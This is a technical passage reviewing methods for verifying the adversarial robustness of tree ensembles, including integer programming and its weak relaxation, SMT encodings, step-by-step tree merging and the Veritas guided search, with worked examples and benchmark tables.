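The leaf that outputs +3 needs x1 to be strictly above 0.9, but the solver can't handle strict inequalities. Kantchelian and colleagues add a guard value of 0.0001, about the size of the solver's numerical tolerance, whenever a feature has to move past an endpoint that the interval excludes. Moving x1 above 0.9 then counts as a change of 0.4001. Lowering x1 to 0.4 still counts as a change of exactly 0.1, because that interval includes its upper endpoint.

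The software that trained the trees determines which end of each interval is open. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) uses intervals that include their lower end for XGBoost models and their upper end for scikit-learn random forests. It also requires the new class to win by a small margin. The wrong-class constraint above has no such margin, so it would accept a tie at zero as a flip.

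The guard is harmless when r* is 0.4, but some models have much smaller radii. The average r* on the web spam data from the first section was 0.00076, so a guard of 0.0001 would be more than an eighth of that.

### Why the linear relaxation is weak

Solvers usually reach the answer to an integer program by branch and bound. They first drop the whole-number requirement, which leaves a linear program that is much easier in theory. Its minimum is a lower bound on r*, since removing a requirement can't raise the minimum. If some threshold variable comes out fractional, the solver splits the problem in two, sets that variable to 0 in one part and 1 in the other, and repeats the process on each. It discards any part whose lower bound is at least the size of the best attack found so far. If the solver stops early, r* still lies between the lowest remaining bound and the size of the best attack.

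For the example, the relaxation gives 0.175, less than half the true 0.4. (These figures ignore the guard value.) Its solution has p₀.₉ = 0.75 and the other three threshold variables at 0. Tree A then has three quarters of its weight on the +1 leaf and one quarter on the +3 leaf, so the total score is

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 3 - 1 - 0.5 = 0$$

and the change to x1 counts as 0.4 - 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.175. No real input does this. The solution is a blend of two cells in the top row of the score table, one with x1 between 0.6 and 0.9 and one with x1 above 0.9. They score -0.5 and +1.5, and the relaxation averages both their scores and their distances. A quarter of the distant cell is enough to lift the average score to zero.

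Blending can loosen the bound much more than this. Suppose the original input scores -1 and another input at distance 0.5 scores +9. A blend of 90% of the first and 10% of the second has a score of 0 and a distance of 0.05, so the relaxation can't give a bound above 0.05, even if r* is 0.5. Ensembles with many trees can easily produce such high scores far from the original input.

In the example, branching once on p₀.₉ is enough, though real models need many more branches. With p₀.₉ set to 1, no blend gets above -0.5, so this branch has no solution. With p₀.₉ set to 0, the ordering constraints force p₀.₆ and p₀.₄ to 0 as well, and r is 0.4.

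Chen and colleagues measured the relaxation on nine datasets. For ordinary boosted trees, its bound was between an eighth and a third of r*. For robustly trained ones it was sometimes much worse, at 4% of r* on HIGGS, the particle physics dataset. The relaxation was also slow, as these averages for ordinary models show:

| Dataset | Exact r* | Relaxation's bound | Time, exact | Time, relaxation |
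|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.064 | 0.012 s | 0.009 s |
| Digits, 2 against 6 | 0.057 | 0.016 | 23 s | 12 s |
| Digits, all ten | 0.011 | 0.003 | 6 min | 5.5 min |
| Clothing images | 0.014 | 0.003 | 19 min | 15 min |
| HIGGS | 0.0028 | 0.00035 | 68 min | 50 min |

This is hard to reconcile with Kantchelian and colleagues' remark that their program is tight in practice. They avoided the large constants that many integer programs use to switch constraints on and off, which are a well-known source of looseness, but they give no figures for the relaxation.

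An integer program for a tree ensemble can be much easier to solve when its constraints give a stronger relaxation. *Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (2017) finds this by comparing two programs for the same trees, although both look for the input with the highest output rather than the smallest change that flips a prediction. *Tight Mixed-Integer Optimization Formulations for Prescriptive Trees* (2023) proves that several newer formulations are tighter still in some situations. Its experiments don't always match the theory, because commercial solvers transform a program in complicated ways before solving it.

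However, a tighter description of the trees wouldn't remove the blend in the example. Both blended cells contain real inputs, so any linear constraints that hold for every real input also hold for their average. The solver has to branch or add constraints that account for the required score.

### How the running time grows

The table above covers a range from 12 milliseconds to more than an hour per input. The breast cancer model has only four trees, while the program for the 300 trees of the HIGGS model has up to 76,800 leaf variables. (On HIGGS, the merging algorithm of the next section takes about a second to compute a somewhat lower bound.)

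Gurobi can find the exact minimum for some large ensembles. Kantchelian and colleagues used it on 100 images of the handwritten digits 2 and 6, and it found the minimum under all four distances for both a boosted model of 1,000 trees of depth 4 and a random forest of 80 trees up to 22 levels deep.

The solver did not finish on a hardened model, which was trained on altered images as well as the originals. This model has 1,000 trees of depth 6, and the search was still opening new branches after a day on a six-core machine. For their comparison, the researchers gave the solver an initial attack from a faster heuristic and used the best attack the solver had found after an hour. The hardened model's published distances are therefore only upper bounds on r*.

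Size is part of the explanation. A tree of depth 6 has up to 63 splits, compared with 15 at depth 4, so the program can have four times as many thresholds. Another likely reason is that hardening pushes the nearest attack further away under the l0 distance it targets, and the solver can discard fewer branches when its best attack is distant. But robust training doesn't always slow the solver. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the time per input rose from 19 to 41 minutes for clothing images but fell from 68 to 59 minutes for HIGGS.

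A general-purpose solver is also slow on problems that have an easy solution. For boosted stumps, sorting the thresholds of each feature gives an exact answer, and Andriushchenko and Hein found that the integer program took between 45 and 5,655 times as long.

### Fixing the radius makes the program easier

Computing robust test error requires only a yes/no check for each test input, so Andriushchenko and Hein changed the program to check whether any solution has a change of at most ε. On their datasets, this was about 100 times faster on average than finding the smallest change. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) likewise describes checking a fixed radius as potentially much easier than finding the minimum.

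One reason is that the solver can stop at the first attack it finds, without proving that no closer one exists. The other is that many variables become fixed, as the running example shows. At ε = 0.2, x1 stays between 0.3 and 0.7, so it can't pass 0.9 and p₀.₉ must be 1. This rules out the harmful blend, which needed p₀.₉ = 0.75, and the highest score in the relaxation is now -0.5. The relaxation alone therefore proves that the input is robust at 0.2, while the relaxation of the original program could prove robustness only up to 0.175.

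The variable p₀.₉ stays fixed at every radius up to 0.4, so in this small example the relaxation certifies the exact radius without branching. This doesn't hold in general, because a larger ensemble has many thresholds inside the allowed range, and their variables can still be fractional.

Even the faster version took 5.5 days on the largest model that Andriushchenko and Hein checked, a classifier for all ten digits with trees up to 30 levels deep. That is about 48 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images. On a model that tells the digits 2 and 6 apart, it took 2.6 minutes for all 1,990 test images.

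### Logical formulas instead of inequalities

The yes/no question can also go to a satisfiability solver, which looks for true/false values that make a logical formula true. Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, extends this to formulas that also contain arithmetic. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020) gives the example "not B, or R > 5", where B is a true/false variable and R is a real number. An SMT solver either finds values that satisfy the formula or proves that none exist.

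*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, the paper that introduced VeriGB, builds its formula from the leaves up. Each leaf becomes a list of the conditions on its path, joined by "and" to a statement of the leaf's output. Each tree is its leaves joined by "or". For tree B, with b as its output, this gives

$$(x_1 \le 0.4 \,\land\, b = 2) \;\lor\; (x_1 > 0.4 \,\land\, b = -1)$$

The full formula joins the formulas for all the trees with "and", defines the score as the sum of the trees' outputs, limits each feature to within ε of its original value, and requires the predicted class to change, so any solution is an attack. It can contain strict inequalities, so it needs no guard value.

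Sato, Kuruma and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges*, write each path as an implication instead:

$$(x_1 \le 0.4 \to b = 2) \;\land\; (x_1 > 0.4 \to b = -1)$$

The two versions are equivalent because every input follows exactly one path. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) uses a third option, a nested "if-then-else", for models of earthquake damage to sloping ground.

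VeriGB speeds up the check by deleting every leaf that no input within ε can reach, and by running a separate thread for each rival class. The first thread to find an attack stops the others. With a limit of 10 minutes per input, the solver Z3 handled all the house-price models with fewer than 500 trees, and timed out on 16% of inputs for those with 500. Depth was a bigger obstacle. These are the results for digit models with 100 trees, when each pixel could change by one grey level out of 255:

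| Depth | Proved robust | Attack found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 15% | 25% | 60% |

The timeouts leave a wide range of possibilities. At depth 10, the true share of robust images could be anything from 15% to 75%.

Sato and colleagues also used house-price data, but they checked rules over the whole range of inputs, such as "the predicted price is always below 10 million dollars". One call to Z3 proved this rule for a model of 100 trees of depth 3 in about a second. The proof took 11 minutes with 200 trees and 14 hours with 300, and with 330 it exceeded their 24-hour limit. VeriGB handled larger models on the same data, probably because a small ε let it delete most of the leaves in advance.

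When the solver finds an input that breaks a rule, the method of Sato and colleagues grows a box around that input, calling the solver at each step, until it finds no more violations next to the box. It then searches for violations elsewhere. The resulting boxes contain every input that breaks the rule, along with some that don't, so a developer can use them to filter inputs before they reach the model. This can take hundreds or thousands of solver calls, and Sato and colleagues consider the method practical for fewer than about 200 trees with a depth below 5.

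### Newer formulations

Much of the recent work on exact solvers comes from research on explaining predictions. A counterfactual explanation describes what a person could change to get a different decision, such as how much more income would turn a loan refusal into an approval. The smallest such change is the minimal perturbation, unless the search is restricted to realistic inputs. In *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, Parmentier and Vidal (2021) introduced OCEAN, a mixed-integer program for this problem, and reported that it took orders of magnitude less computation than earlier programs.

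Khouna and colleagues compared OCEAN, running on a 2020s version of Gurobi, with three alternatives. Their own method uses constraint programming, in which each variable takes a value from a finite list and the solver keeps removing values that have become impossible. Each numerical feature needs only one variable, which holds the number of the feature's interval. In the running example, x1 would have four possible values with penalties of 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4, and the solver would look up the penalty instead of computing it from three binary variables.

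The main tests used 100 trees of depth 5, ten datasets and l1 distance, with a limit of 15 minutes per input. Constraint programming and OCEAN both found the proven minimum for more than 99% of inputs. For random forests that average numerical scores, median times ranged across datasets from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds with constraint programming and from 5.8 to 62 seconds with OCEAN. Much of this gap comes from setup, since the two took about equally long once the solver had started. OCEAN is therefore still a reasonable choice when one model is checked on many inputs and the setup can be reused.

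For forests in which each tree casts a single vote, the fastest method was MaxSAT, a variant of satisfiability solving that minimises the total weight of the conditions it breaks. Counting votes is easy to express in pure logic, whereas adding up numerical scores takes very large formulas. The SMT-based method, which runs on Z3 as VeriGB does, was the fastest in only one of 3,380 comparisons. This counts against using SMT to find the minimum, but it doesn't show how VeriGB would compare at a small fixed radius, where it can delete most leaves before the solver starts.

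Khouna and colleagues tested l0, l1 and l2 costs but not l-infinity, the distance used in most robustness research. Their largest ensembles had 500 trees of depth 5, or 100 trees of depth 8, so these newer methods remain untested on models the size of the HIGGS ensemble.

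## How does merging trees step by step tighten the lower bound?

The integer program took more than an hour per input on the HIGGS model. Chen and colleagues' algorithm takes 1.3 seconds on the same model and certifies about 79% of r* on average. It starts from a crude upper bound on the score within a fixed distance of the input. It then merges the trees in small groups, so the bound accounts for more and more of the overlaps between leaf boxes. Each round of merging usually takes much more computation than the one before. The last round makes the bound exact, but on large models the algorithm runs out of time or memory long before that.

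### From a bound on the score to a bound on r*

For an input in the negative class, let v*(ε) be the highest score of any input within l-infinity distance ε of it. As the first section explained, any upper bound on v*(ε) that is below zero proves that r* is at least ε. Overestimating v*(ε) can therefore shrink the certified radius, but it can't produce a false certificate.

Binary search finds the largest ε that passes this check, and that ε is the certified radius. The search works because the bounds in this section never fall as ε grows. A wider range touches every leaf box that a narrower one does, and perhaps more. A tighter bound stays negative up to a larger ε, so it certifies a larger radius.

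The starting point is the crude check from the first section, the sum of each tree's highest reachable output:

$$v^*(\epsilon) \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_{i \in V_k} v_i$$

Here V_k is the set of reachable leaves of tree k, and v_i is the output of leaf i. Using this sum is equivalent to drawing an edge between every two leaves from different trees in the graph of overlapping boxes. The extra edges can create cliques that match no input, but they don't remove any clique that matches one, so the sum never falls below v*(ε). At ε = 0.2 in the running example, the sum is +2.5.

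Researchers still use such sums in other work, where they are loose for the same reason. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad et al., 2026) studies how to train boosted trees so that rejected applicants can reverse the decision with a change they could realistically make. An earlier training method, RABIT, adds up the worst leaf value that the applicant could reach in each tree. Hossain and colleagues point out that a single action rarely reaches the worst leaves of different trees at once.

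### Merging two trees into one

To merge trees A and B, the algorithm lists every pair of reachable leaves, one from each tree, whose boxes overlap. Each pair becomes a merged leaf. Its box is the intersection of the two boxes, and its output is the sum of the two outputs. The merged leaves behave like the leaves of one larger tree, whose output at every input in range is A + B. At ε = 0.2, that tree has three leaves:

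| Merged leaf | Output of A + B |
|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0.4 | -1 + 2 = **+1** |
| 0.4 < x1 ≤ 0.6 | -1 - 1 = **-2** |
| 0.6 < x1 ≤ 0.9 | 1 - 1 = **0** |

A's +1 leaf and B's +2 leaf don't overlap, so no input can reach both and produce the +3 used in the crude bound. The highest output of A + B is +1. Tree C still adds at most -0.5, so the bound falls from +2.5 to +0.5.

This is still positive, so the algorithm merges the result with tree C. The merged leaf with output +1 requires x1 to be at most 0.4, so it overlaps C's -2.5 and -2 leaves but not its -0.5 leaf. The highest total is now 0 - 0.5 = -0.5, when x1 is above 0.6 and x2 is above 0.65. This bound is negative, so the input is robust at 0.2.

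Repeating the calculation at other radii gives the certified radius at each stage:

| Stage | Score bound at ε = 0.2 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| No merging | +2.5 | 0.10 |
| A and B merged | +0.5 | 0.15 |
| All three merged | -0.5 | 0.40 |

Without merging, the bound turns positive at a radius just past 0.10, where A's +1 leaf becomes reachable and B's +2 leaf already is. Once A and B are merged, their sum stays at +1 or less for every radius up to 0.4. The bound then turns positive only when x2 can pass 0.65 and raise C's output to -0.5, which happens just past 0.15. With all three trees merged, the bound turns positive only when a real attack exists, which first happens just past 0.40.

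For a larger ensemble, the algorithm splits the K trees into groups of T consecutive trees and merges each group into one tree. It repeats this on the merged trees until it has completed L levels, then adds up the highest output of each remaining tree. Each remaining tree combines T^L original trees, so two levels of pairs give the same bound as one level of groups of four.

Within a group, the algorithm merges the first two trees, then compares each merged leaf with each leaf of the third tree, and so on. One comparison with the merged leaf's box is enough, because axis-parallel boxes that overlap in pairs also share a common point. If the early merges eliminate many pairs, the later ones require far fewer comparisons.

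### Why the bound can only fall, and why the cost explodes

For any two trees,

$$\max_{i,j \text{ overlapping}} (v_i + v_j) \;\le\; \max_i v_i + \max_j v_j$$

since the right-hand side is the maximum over all pairs, overlapping or not. The same holds for larger groups, so another level can't raise the bound. Nor can it push the bound below v*(ε). The leaves that a real input reaches all contain that input, so they overlap, and merging never removes their combination.

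Once a single tree is left, its leaves are exactly the possible leaf combinations within range, and the highest output equals v*(ε). Merging K trees in groups of T takes log_T K levels, rounded up, so 300 trees merged in pairs take nine levels. The lists of leaves can grow very long, however. If each tree has 10 reachable leaves and all the boxes overlap, merging in pairs gives lists of 100 leaves after one level, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10^16 after four. In practice many pairs don't overlap, which slows the growth, but the worst case remains exponential in the number of trees.

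The full list of possible leaf combinations would be useful for more than robustness. *OC-space* (2026) treats this set as a common basis for verifying tree ensembles. It shows that searching the set can answer many kinds of question, including ones about fairness, in time linear or quadratic in the set's size. That size is the obstacle for large ensembles.

### A bound along a path of trees

When merging stops early, the final sum does not account for any overlaps between the remaining trees. Chen and colleagues also give a tighter final step that uses some of those overlaps. They put the trees in a fixed order and consider paths that pick one leaf from each tree, where each leaf must overlap the next one. The highest total along any such path is an upper bound on the score, because the leaves that an input reaches always form such a path.

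Dynamic programming finds this path without listing all the others. For each leaf i, the algorithm stores d_i, the highest total of any path that ends there:

$$d_i = v_i + \max_{j \text{ in the previous tree, overlapping } i} d_j$$

In the example at ε = 0.2, with the trees in the order A, B, C and no merging, the values are:

| Tree | Leaf output | Overlapping leaves in the previous tree | Best total |
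|---|---|---|---|
| A | -1 | | -1 |
| A | +1 | | +1 |
| B | +2 | A's -1 | +1 |
| B | -1 | A's -1 and +1 | 0 |
| C | -2.5 | B's +2 and -1 | -1.5 |
| C | -2 | B's +2 | -1 |
| C | -0.5 | B's -1 | **-0.5** |

The highest total in the last tree is -0.5, which is the exact value of v*(0.2). The path bound also certifies the full radius of 0.40 here.

But that depends on the order of the trees. In the order B, A, C, the best path goes from B's +2 leaf to A's -1 leaf to C's -0.5 leaf, which totals +0.5. Each leaf overlaps the next, but B's leaf needs x1 at most 0.4 and C's needs x1 above 0.4, so no input can reach both. The path bound doesn't account for this conflict because B and C are no longer neighbours, and the certified radius falls to 0.15. With C in the middle, the radius is 0.10.

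Whatever order the trees are in, the path bound is at least as tight as the plain sum after one more level of merging in pairs. That extra level would require the leaves chosen from trees 1 and 2 to overlap, those from trees 3 and 4 to overlap, and so on. The path bound also requires overlaps between trees 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Computing the path bound takes about twice as many comparisons as the extra level, but the algorithm stores only one number per leaf instead of a long list of pairs.

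### Results on nine datasets

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on boosted models with between 4 and 1,000 trees, trained with XGBoost. These are the results for ordinary models, using the plain sum after merging. The times cover all ten steps of the binary search:

| Dataset | Trees | Trees per merged group | Certified radius ÷ r* | Time per input | Speedup over integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
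| Breast cancer | 4 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.001 s | 12 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 9 | 0.86 | 0.018 s | 3.4 |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.10 s | 46 (printed as 4.6) |
| Forest cover | 80 | 8 | 0.79 | 3.4 s | 105 |
| Web spam | 100 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.40 s | 117 |
| Digits, all ten | 200 | 4 | 1.00 | 5.1 s | 71 |
| Clothing images | 200 | 2 | 0.86 | 11.8 s | 97 |
| HIGGS | 300 | 4 | 0.79 | 1.3 s | 3,163 |
| Digits, 2 against 6 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.59 s | 39 |

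The published speedup on the ijcnn1 benchmark is 4.6, but the published times give a speedup of about 46. The integer program took 4.64 seconds and merging took 0.101 seconds. One of the printed numbers probably has a misplaced decimal point.

The certified radius is between 66% and 100% of r*, even though most of these runs merged only two or four trees at a time. On the same models, the linear relaxation of the integer program reached at most a third of r*. But this comparison may overstate merging's advantage, because Chen and colleagues relaxed the program that minimises the change, and fixing the radius in advance can make the relaxation much tighter.

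The speedups in the table are also measured against the integer program that minimises the change. Fixing the radius made that program about 100 times faster in Andriushchenko and Hein's experiments, but it would make merging at most about ten times faster, because merging would run one check instead of ten. Merging's advantage could therefore be roughly ten times smaller than the table suggests when computing robust test error at a single radius.

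Some of the ratios are less precise than they look. For forest cover, HIGGS, clothing images and the ten digits, the average r* comes from 50 inputs and the average certified radius from 500. The perfect score on the ten digits comes from two averages that both round to 0.011, so the true ratio could be several percentage points lower. On web spam, the binary search may cause part of the loss. If it started from the range between 0 and 1, ten halvings would leave an uncertainty of about 0.001, which is more than the average r*.

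On robustly trained models, the certified radius was between 70% and 100% of r*, and the speedups ranged from 4.3 to 2,511 times. The best example is a 200-tree model for all ten digits. Merging proved an accuracy of at least 78% at radius 0.2, so the robust test error is at most 22%, compared with an ordinary test error of 2%. Verification took 12.6 seconds per image, while the integer program took about 10 minutes. The 12.6 seconds matches the published time for a full ten-step search, so a single check at 0.2 should be faster.

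### What the path bound and larger groups add

With the same groups as before, the path bound gave modest gains and sometimes took much longer to compute. On the ordinary HIGGS model, the average certified radius rose from 0.0022 to 0.0023 while the time rose from 1.3 to 22 seconds. On web spam, the radius barely changed and the time rose eightfold. The gain was clearer on the digits 2 and 6, where the radius rose from 0.046 to 0.050 with four times the computation. The extra time goes into comparing the leaves of neighbouring merged trees, which is slow once merging has made the lists of leaves long.

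The path bound is a better deal when it replaces a level of merging. In five of the experiments, Chen and colleagues halved the group size when they switched to it:

| Model | Larger groups, plain sum | Groups half the size, path bound |
|---|---|---|
| ijcnn1, ordinary | 0.026 in 0.10 s | 0.027 in 0.05 s |
| Digits, ordinary | 0.011 in 5.1 s | 0.011 in 5.1 s |
| Digits, robust | 0.253 in 12.6 s | 0.264 in 7.7 s |
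| Forest cover, robust | 0.032 in 4.8 s | 0.035 in 3.7 s |
| 2 against 6, robust | 0.308 in 3.7 s | 0.309 in 5.9 s |

The radius never fell, as expected from the argument about neighbouring pairs. The computation was also faster in three of the five cases. For the robust digit model, the result matched the average r* to three decimal places.

Chen and colleagues varied the group size T from 2 to 4 and the number of levels L from 1 to 6 on two 20-tree models, an ordinary one for diabetes and a robust one for ijcnn1. The certified radius approached r* as L grew, and larger groups gave a tighter bound at each level. With 20 trees, pairs need five levels to reach the exact answer, while groups of three or four need three. The researchers also varied the size of a robust ijcnn1 model from 20 to 100 trees, merging pairs for one or two levels or groups of three for one level. The running time grew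 more slowly than the integer program's.

Merging did less well in an independent test by Devos and colleagues, who introduced the competing search algorithm in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*. They ran the original merging code on seven of the nine datasets. They kept the published tree counts and depths but tuned the learning rate themselves, so their models were not identical to the original ones. The lower bound from merging ranged from 46% of r* (HIGGS) to 92% (digits 2 against 6). Merging was 3 to 922 times as fast as the integer program, which they ran on a newer version of Gurobi and found to be faster than earlier reports suggested.

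The running time also varied widely between inputs. On forest cover, merging took 2.9 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 32 seconds, probably because a few inputs had many overlapping leaves in range.

### More than two classes

With more than two classes, Chen and colleagues compare the predicted class with one rival at a time. For a boosted model, they combine the trees of both classes into one ensemble and flip the signs of the predicted class's outputs, so the total starts negative and turns positive when the rival outscores the predicted class. The two-class algorithm then applies unchanged. A digit classifier needs nine such comparisons per image.

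(The paper describes flipping the signs of the rival's trees, but that would make the starting score positive. The trees of the predicted class are the ones to flip.)

Multi-class random forests take less computation to handle than boosted models. Each leaf of a forest holds a probability for every class, so all classes share the same K trees. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) explain in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* that subtracting one class's probability from the other's in each leaf gives a two-class ensemble of K trees, whereas a boosted model needs 2K.

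Comparing classes in pairs is enough to find r* if the attacker only wants a wrong answer. The predicted class changes exactly when at least one rival overtakes it, so r* is the smallest exact radius over all rivals. But a targeted attack needs one particular class to beat all the others at the same input, which separate comparisons can't establish.

Devos, Cascioli and Davis give a small forest with three classes and three features: age, height and body mass index. No input makes this forest predict the first class, even though the first class wins each pairwise comparison for some input. It beats the second class only at heights below 200 and the third only at heights of 200 or more. For a person aged 32 with a height of 175 and an index of 20, the totals for the three classes are 15, 6 and 18, so the first class beats the second but loses to the third. If the height is 201 instead, the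 totals are 16, 20 and 8, so the first class beats the third but loses to the second.

The researchers generated about 136,000 targeted problems from seven datasets. On the six real datasets, the separate comparisons were inconclusive in 7% to 30% of cases for boosted trees and in 9% to 27% for random forests. The paper's introduction describes these cases as incorrect results of robustness checking in general, but the proof and the counts cover only targeted attacks.

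Certified radii remain valid even for targeted attacks. If the target class can't outscore one particular class within ε, the model can't predict it within ε. The largest pairwise radius is therefore a sound lower bound on the targeted r*, though it may be smaller than r* even when every pairwise radius is exact.

### Few steps, no guidance and no attack

In theory, merging is an anytime algorithm, but it has few stopping points. Merging in pairs takes at most log₂ K levels, and Devos and colleagues found that it stalls after two or three levels. For ten random inputs from the forest cover data, two levels took 0.43 seconds on average and three took 11 seconds. At four levels, the program ran out of its 8 GB of memory after 8.5 minutes and returned nothing.

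Devos and colleagues' conclusion that no parameter setting gives a time between 0.43 and 11 seconds seems too strong. Two levels of pairs make groups of four trees and three levels make groups of eight, but a single level with T set to 5, 6 or 7 would make groups of sizes in between. The user would still have to choose the size in advance, without knowing how long the merging will take or how much it will tighten the bound.

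Another weakness is that the algorithm merges neighbouring trees whether or not this improves the bound. The running example shows how much the choice matters at ε = 0.2:

| First merge | Score bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | +0.5 | 0.15 |
| B with C | +1 | 0.10 |
| A with C | +2.5 | 0.10 |

Merging A with C does not improve the bound, because their highest reachable leaves, +1 and -0.5, overlap. The conflict is between A's +1 and B's +2, and it remains until B joins the group. Merging can waste far more work in large ensembles, because it lists every overlapping combination in a group, including those with outputs too low to ever be part of an attack. Devos and colleagues found that most of this work does not improve the bound.

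Merging isn't guaranteed to find an attack unless it runs to the last level. After A and B are merged, the bound of +0.5 combines a merged leaf that needs x1 at most 0.4 with a leaf of C that needs x1 above 0.4. No input can satisfy both conditions, so a positive bound doesn't establish whether an attack exists. If the best leaves of all the remaining trees overlap within range, any point in that overlap reaches the bound, which is then exact, but the algorithm doesn't look for such cases.

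A user who wants an upper bound on r* therefore needs a separate attack. The method of Hossain and colleagues for finding changes within a set limit suggests one. It passes through the trees once and keeps a single box of inputs. At each tree, it chooses the reachable branch with the best guaranteed output and shrinks the box to fit that branch. If the guaranteed outputs sum to more than zero, the box contains an input within the limit that has a positive score, which in robustness terms is an attack. This takes milliseconds per person, but it can miss attacks that exist because it never revisits a choice.

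## Does a guided search reach tight bounds sooner?

A guided search usually reaches tight bounds sooner than merging does. Devos and colleagues built a search algorithm called Veritas, which assembles leaf combinations one tree at a time and always extends the combination that could still reach the highest score. In their tests on seven datasets, Veritas certified between 85.5% and 99.5% of r* on average, while merging certified between 46% and 92%. Merging was faster on three of the datasets.

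### Extending the most promising combination

A partial combination contains one leaf from each of the first few trees, with boxes that all overlap. Veritas first deletes every leaf that no input within ε can reach. It then gives each partial combination s the value

$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s)$$

where g(s) is the sum of the outputs of the chosen leaves. For h(s), the algorithm takes the highest output in each remaining tree among the leaves that overlap all the chosen ones, and adds these up.

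The search starts with an empty combination, whose value is the crude bound from the first section. It keeps a list of open combinations. Each expansion removes the one with the highest value and replaces it with all its extensions by one leaf of the next tree. This is standard A* search, used to find a maximum instead of a shortest path.

The value f(s) is an upper bound on the score of any input within ε that reaches all the leaves in s. In each remaining tree, such an input reaches a leaf whose box overlaps the chosen boxes, because the input lies in all of these boxes. That leaf was therefore among the candidates when the algorithm took the maximum.

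Every input in range also belongs to exactly one open combination, since it reaches exactly one leaf of the next tree. So at any moment, the highest value on the list is an upper bound on the score. The bound can't rise, because each extension picks a leaf that was already included in h(s) and can only remove candidates from the other trees. When a complete combination reaches the top of the list, its value is an actual score, and the bound is exact.

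At ε = 0.2 in the running example, the search goes as follows:

| Expansions | Open combinations and their values | Score bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty: +2.5 | **+2.5** |
| 1 | A's -1: +0.5; A's +1: -0.5 | **+0.5** |
| 2 | A's +1: -0.5; A's -1 with B's +2: -1; A's -1 with B's -1: -2.5 | **-0.5** |

After two expansions, the bound is negative, so the input is certified. Merging produced the same three bounds but had to list all six possible leaf combinations to reach -0.5, while the search has not completed any.

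The order of the trees matters here too. If the search starts with tree B, the two open combinations have values of -1 and -0.5, so one expansion is enough.

At a radius of 0.45, the same search finds the attack. The bound starts at +4.5 and falls to +1.5 when tree A's +3 leaf comes to the top. Two more expansions add B's -1 and C's -0.5, which completes the combination. Any input in its box and within the radius, such as (0.92, 0.7), flips the prediction.

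In the worst case, Veritas takes time exponential in the number of trees, as merging does. Each new combination also requires up to one overlap check for every leaf of every remaining tree, and merging avoids these checks. But Veritas keeps combinations with low values on its list and never extends them, so it uses little memory, at most 150 MB in the seven-dataset comparison.

### A relaxed search for attacks

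On a large ensemble, the plain search can run out of time before it completes any combination. It then has an upper bound on the score but no concrete input. Veritas therefore also runs a relaxed search, which ranks combinations by

$$g(s) + w\,h(s), \qquad 0 < w \le 1$$

A smaller w gives less weight to the unfinished trees, which is meant to favour nearly complete combinations. Completed combinations supply the concrete inputs that raise the lower bound mentioned in the first section. After completing a combination, the algorithm can raise w and continue with the same list.

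Devos and colleagues state that if the relaxed search returns an input with score T, then the highest score v* is at most T/w. This can't be right when T is negative, because T/w is then lower than T, and v* is at least T. Suppose s is the open combination that contains the best input. The search chose the completed combination over s, so

$$T \;\ge\; g(s) + w\,h(s) \;=\; (1-w)\,g(s) + w\,f(s) \;\ge\; (1-w)\,g(s) + w\,v^*$$

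The guarantee holds if g(s) is at least zero, which is certain only when all leaf outputs are non-negative. Boosted trees normally have some negative leaf outputs.

In the example at ε = 0.2 with w = 0.5, the relaxed search returns the true maximum of -0.5, but the formula would put the maximum at -1 or below. The relaxed search also takes five expansions instead of four. Here h(s) is mostly negative, so halving it makes unfinished combinations look better rather than worse.

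Adding a constant to every leaf of a tree removes its negative outputs, and subtracting the same constant from the total leaves the score unchanged. With 1 added to tree A, 1 to tree B and 2.5 to tree C, the relaxed search finds the best combination after three expansions. The guarantee now holds. The shifted score is 4, so v* + 4.5 is at most 8 and v* is at most 3.5, which is looser than the crude bound of 2.5.

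None of this affects the certificates or the attacks, since the upper bound comes from the plain search and the lower bound from running the model on a real input. Devos, Cascioli and Davis describe a later version of Veritas with a better guarantee. It takes the open combinations whose values are within a fixed margin of the highest and picks one by a second rule, such as choosing the deepest. The first combination it completes is then within that margin of v*, whatever the signs of the leaves.

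### Small digit models and larger stress tests

The 2020 preprint by Devos and colleagues compares Veritas with merging on a digit classifier of 50 trees of depth 5. For each of 1,260 pairs of an image and a target digit, both methods ran a ten-step binary search, which makes 12,600 bound calculations. Each calculation was limited to 10 seconds and 4 GB of memory.

Veritas gave a tighter bound on the score every time. This led to a larger certified radius in only 15.5% of the searches, because a tighter bound changes a binary search only if it falls below zero where the other bound doesn't. In 99% of the searches, Veritas proved that its radius was optimal. It found an attack within one distance and ruled out attacks within a slightly smaller one, with only one whole number of grey levels between the two. Since pixel values are whole numbers, that number is the minimal distance.

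Veritas reached merging's best bound sooner than merging did in 98% of the calculations, and more than 1,000 times sooner in 59%.

Robustness queries are fairly easy because a small ε rules out most leaves. As a stress test, the researchers removed the limit on distance and asked for the highest score an ensemble can output. They used four datasets and up to 400 trees, with two minutes per query. Veritas produced tighter bounds than merging in every case, but in two cases on Allstate, a dataset of insurance claims, it found no concrete input within the two minutes.

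A third experiment restricted the features to random intervals, with anywhere from 10% to nearly all of the leaves still reachable. The table shows how often each method found the exact maximum within 30 seconds:

| Dataset | 25 trees: Veritas | 25 trees: merging | 200 trees: Veritas | 200 trees: merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 100% | 74.2% | 86.7% | 17.5% |
| Forest cover | 100% | 42.5% | 46.4% | 8.1% |
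| Allstate | 85.8% | 11.1% | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| Higgs | 74.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% | 6.7% |

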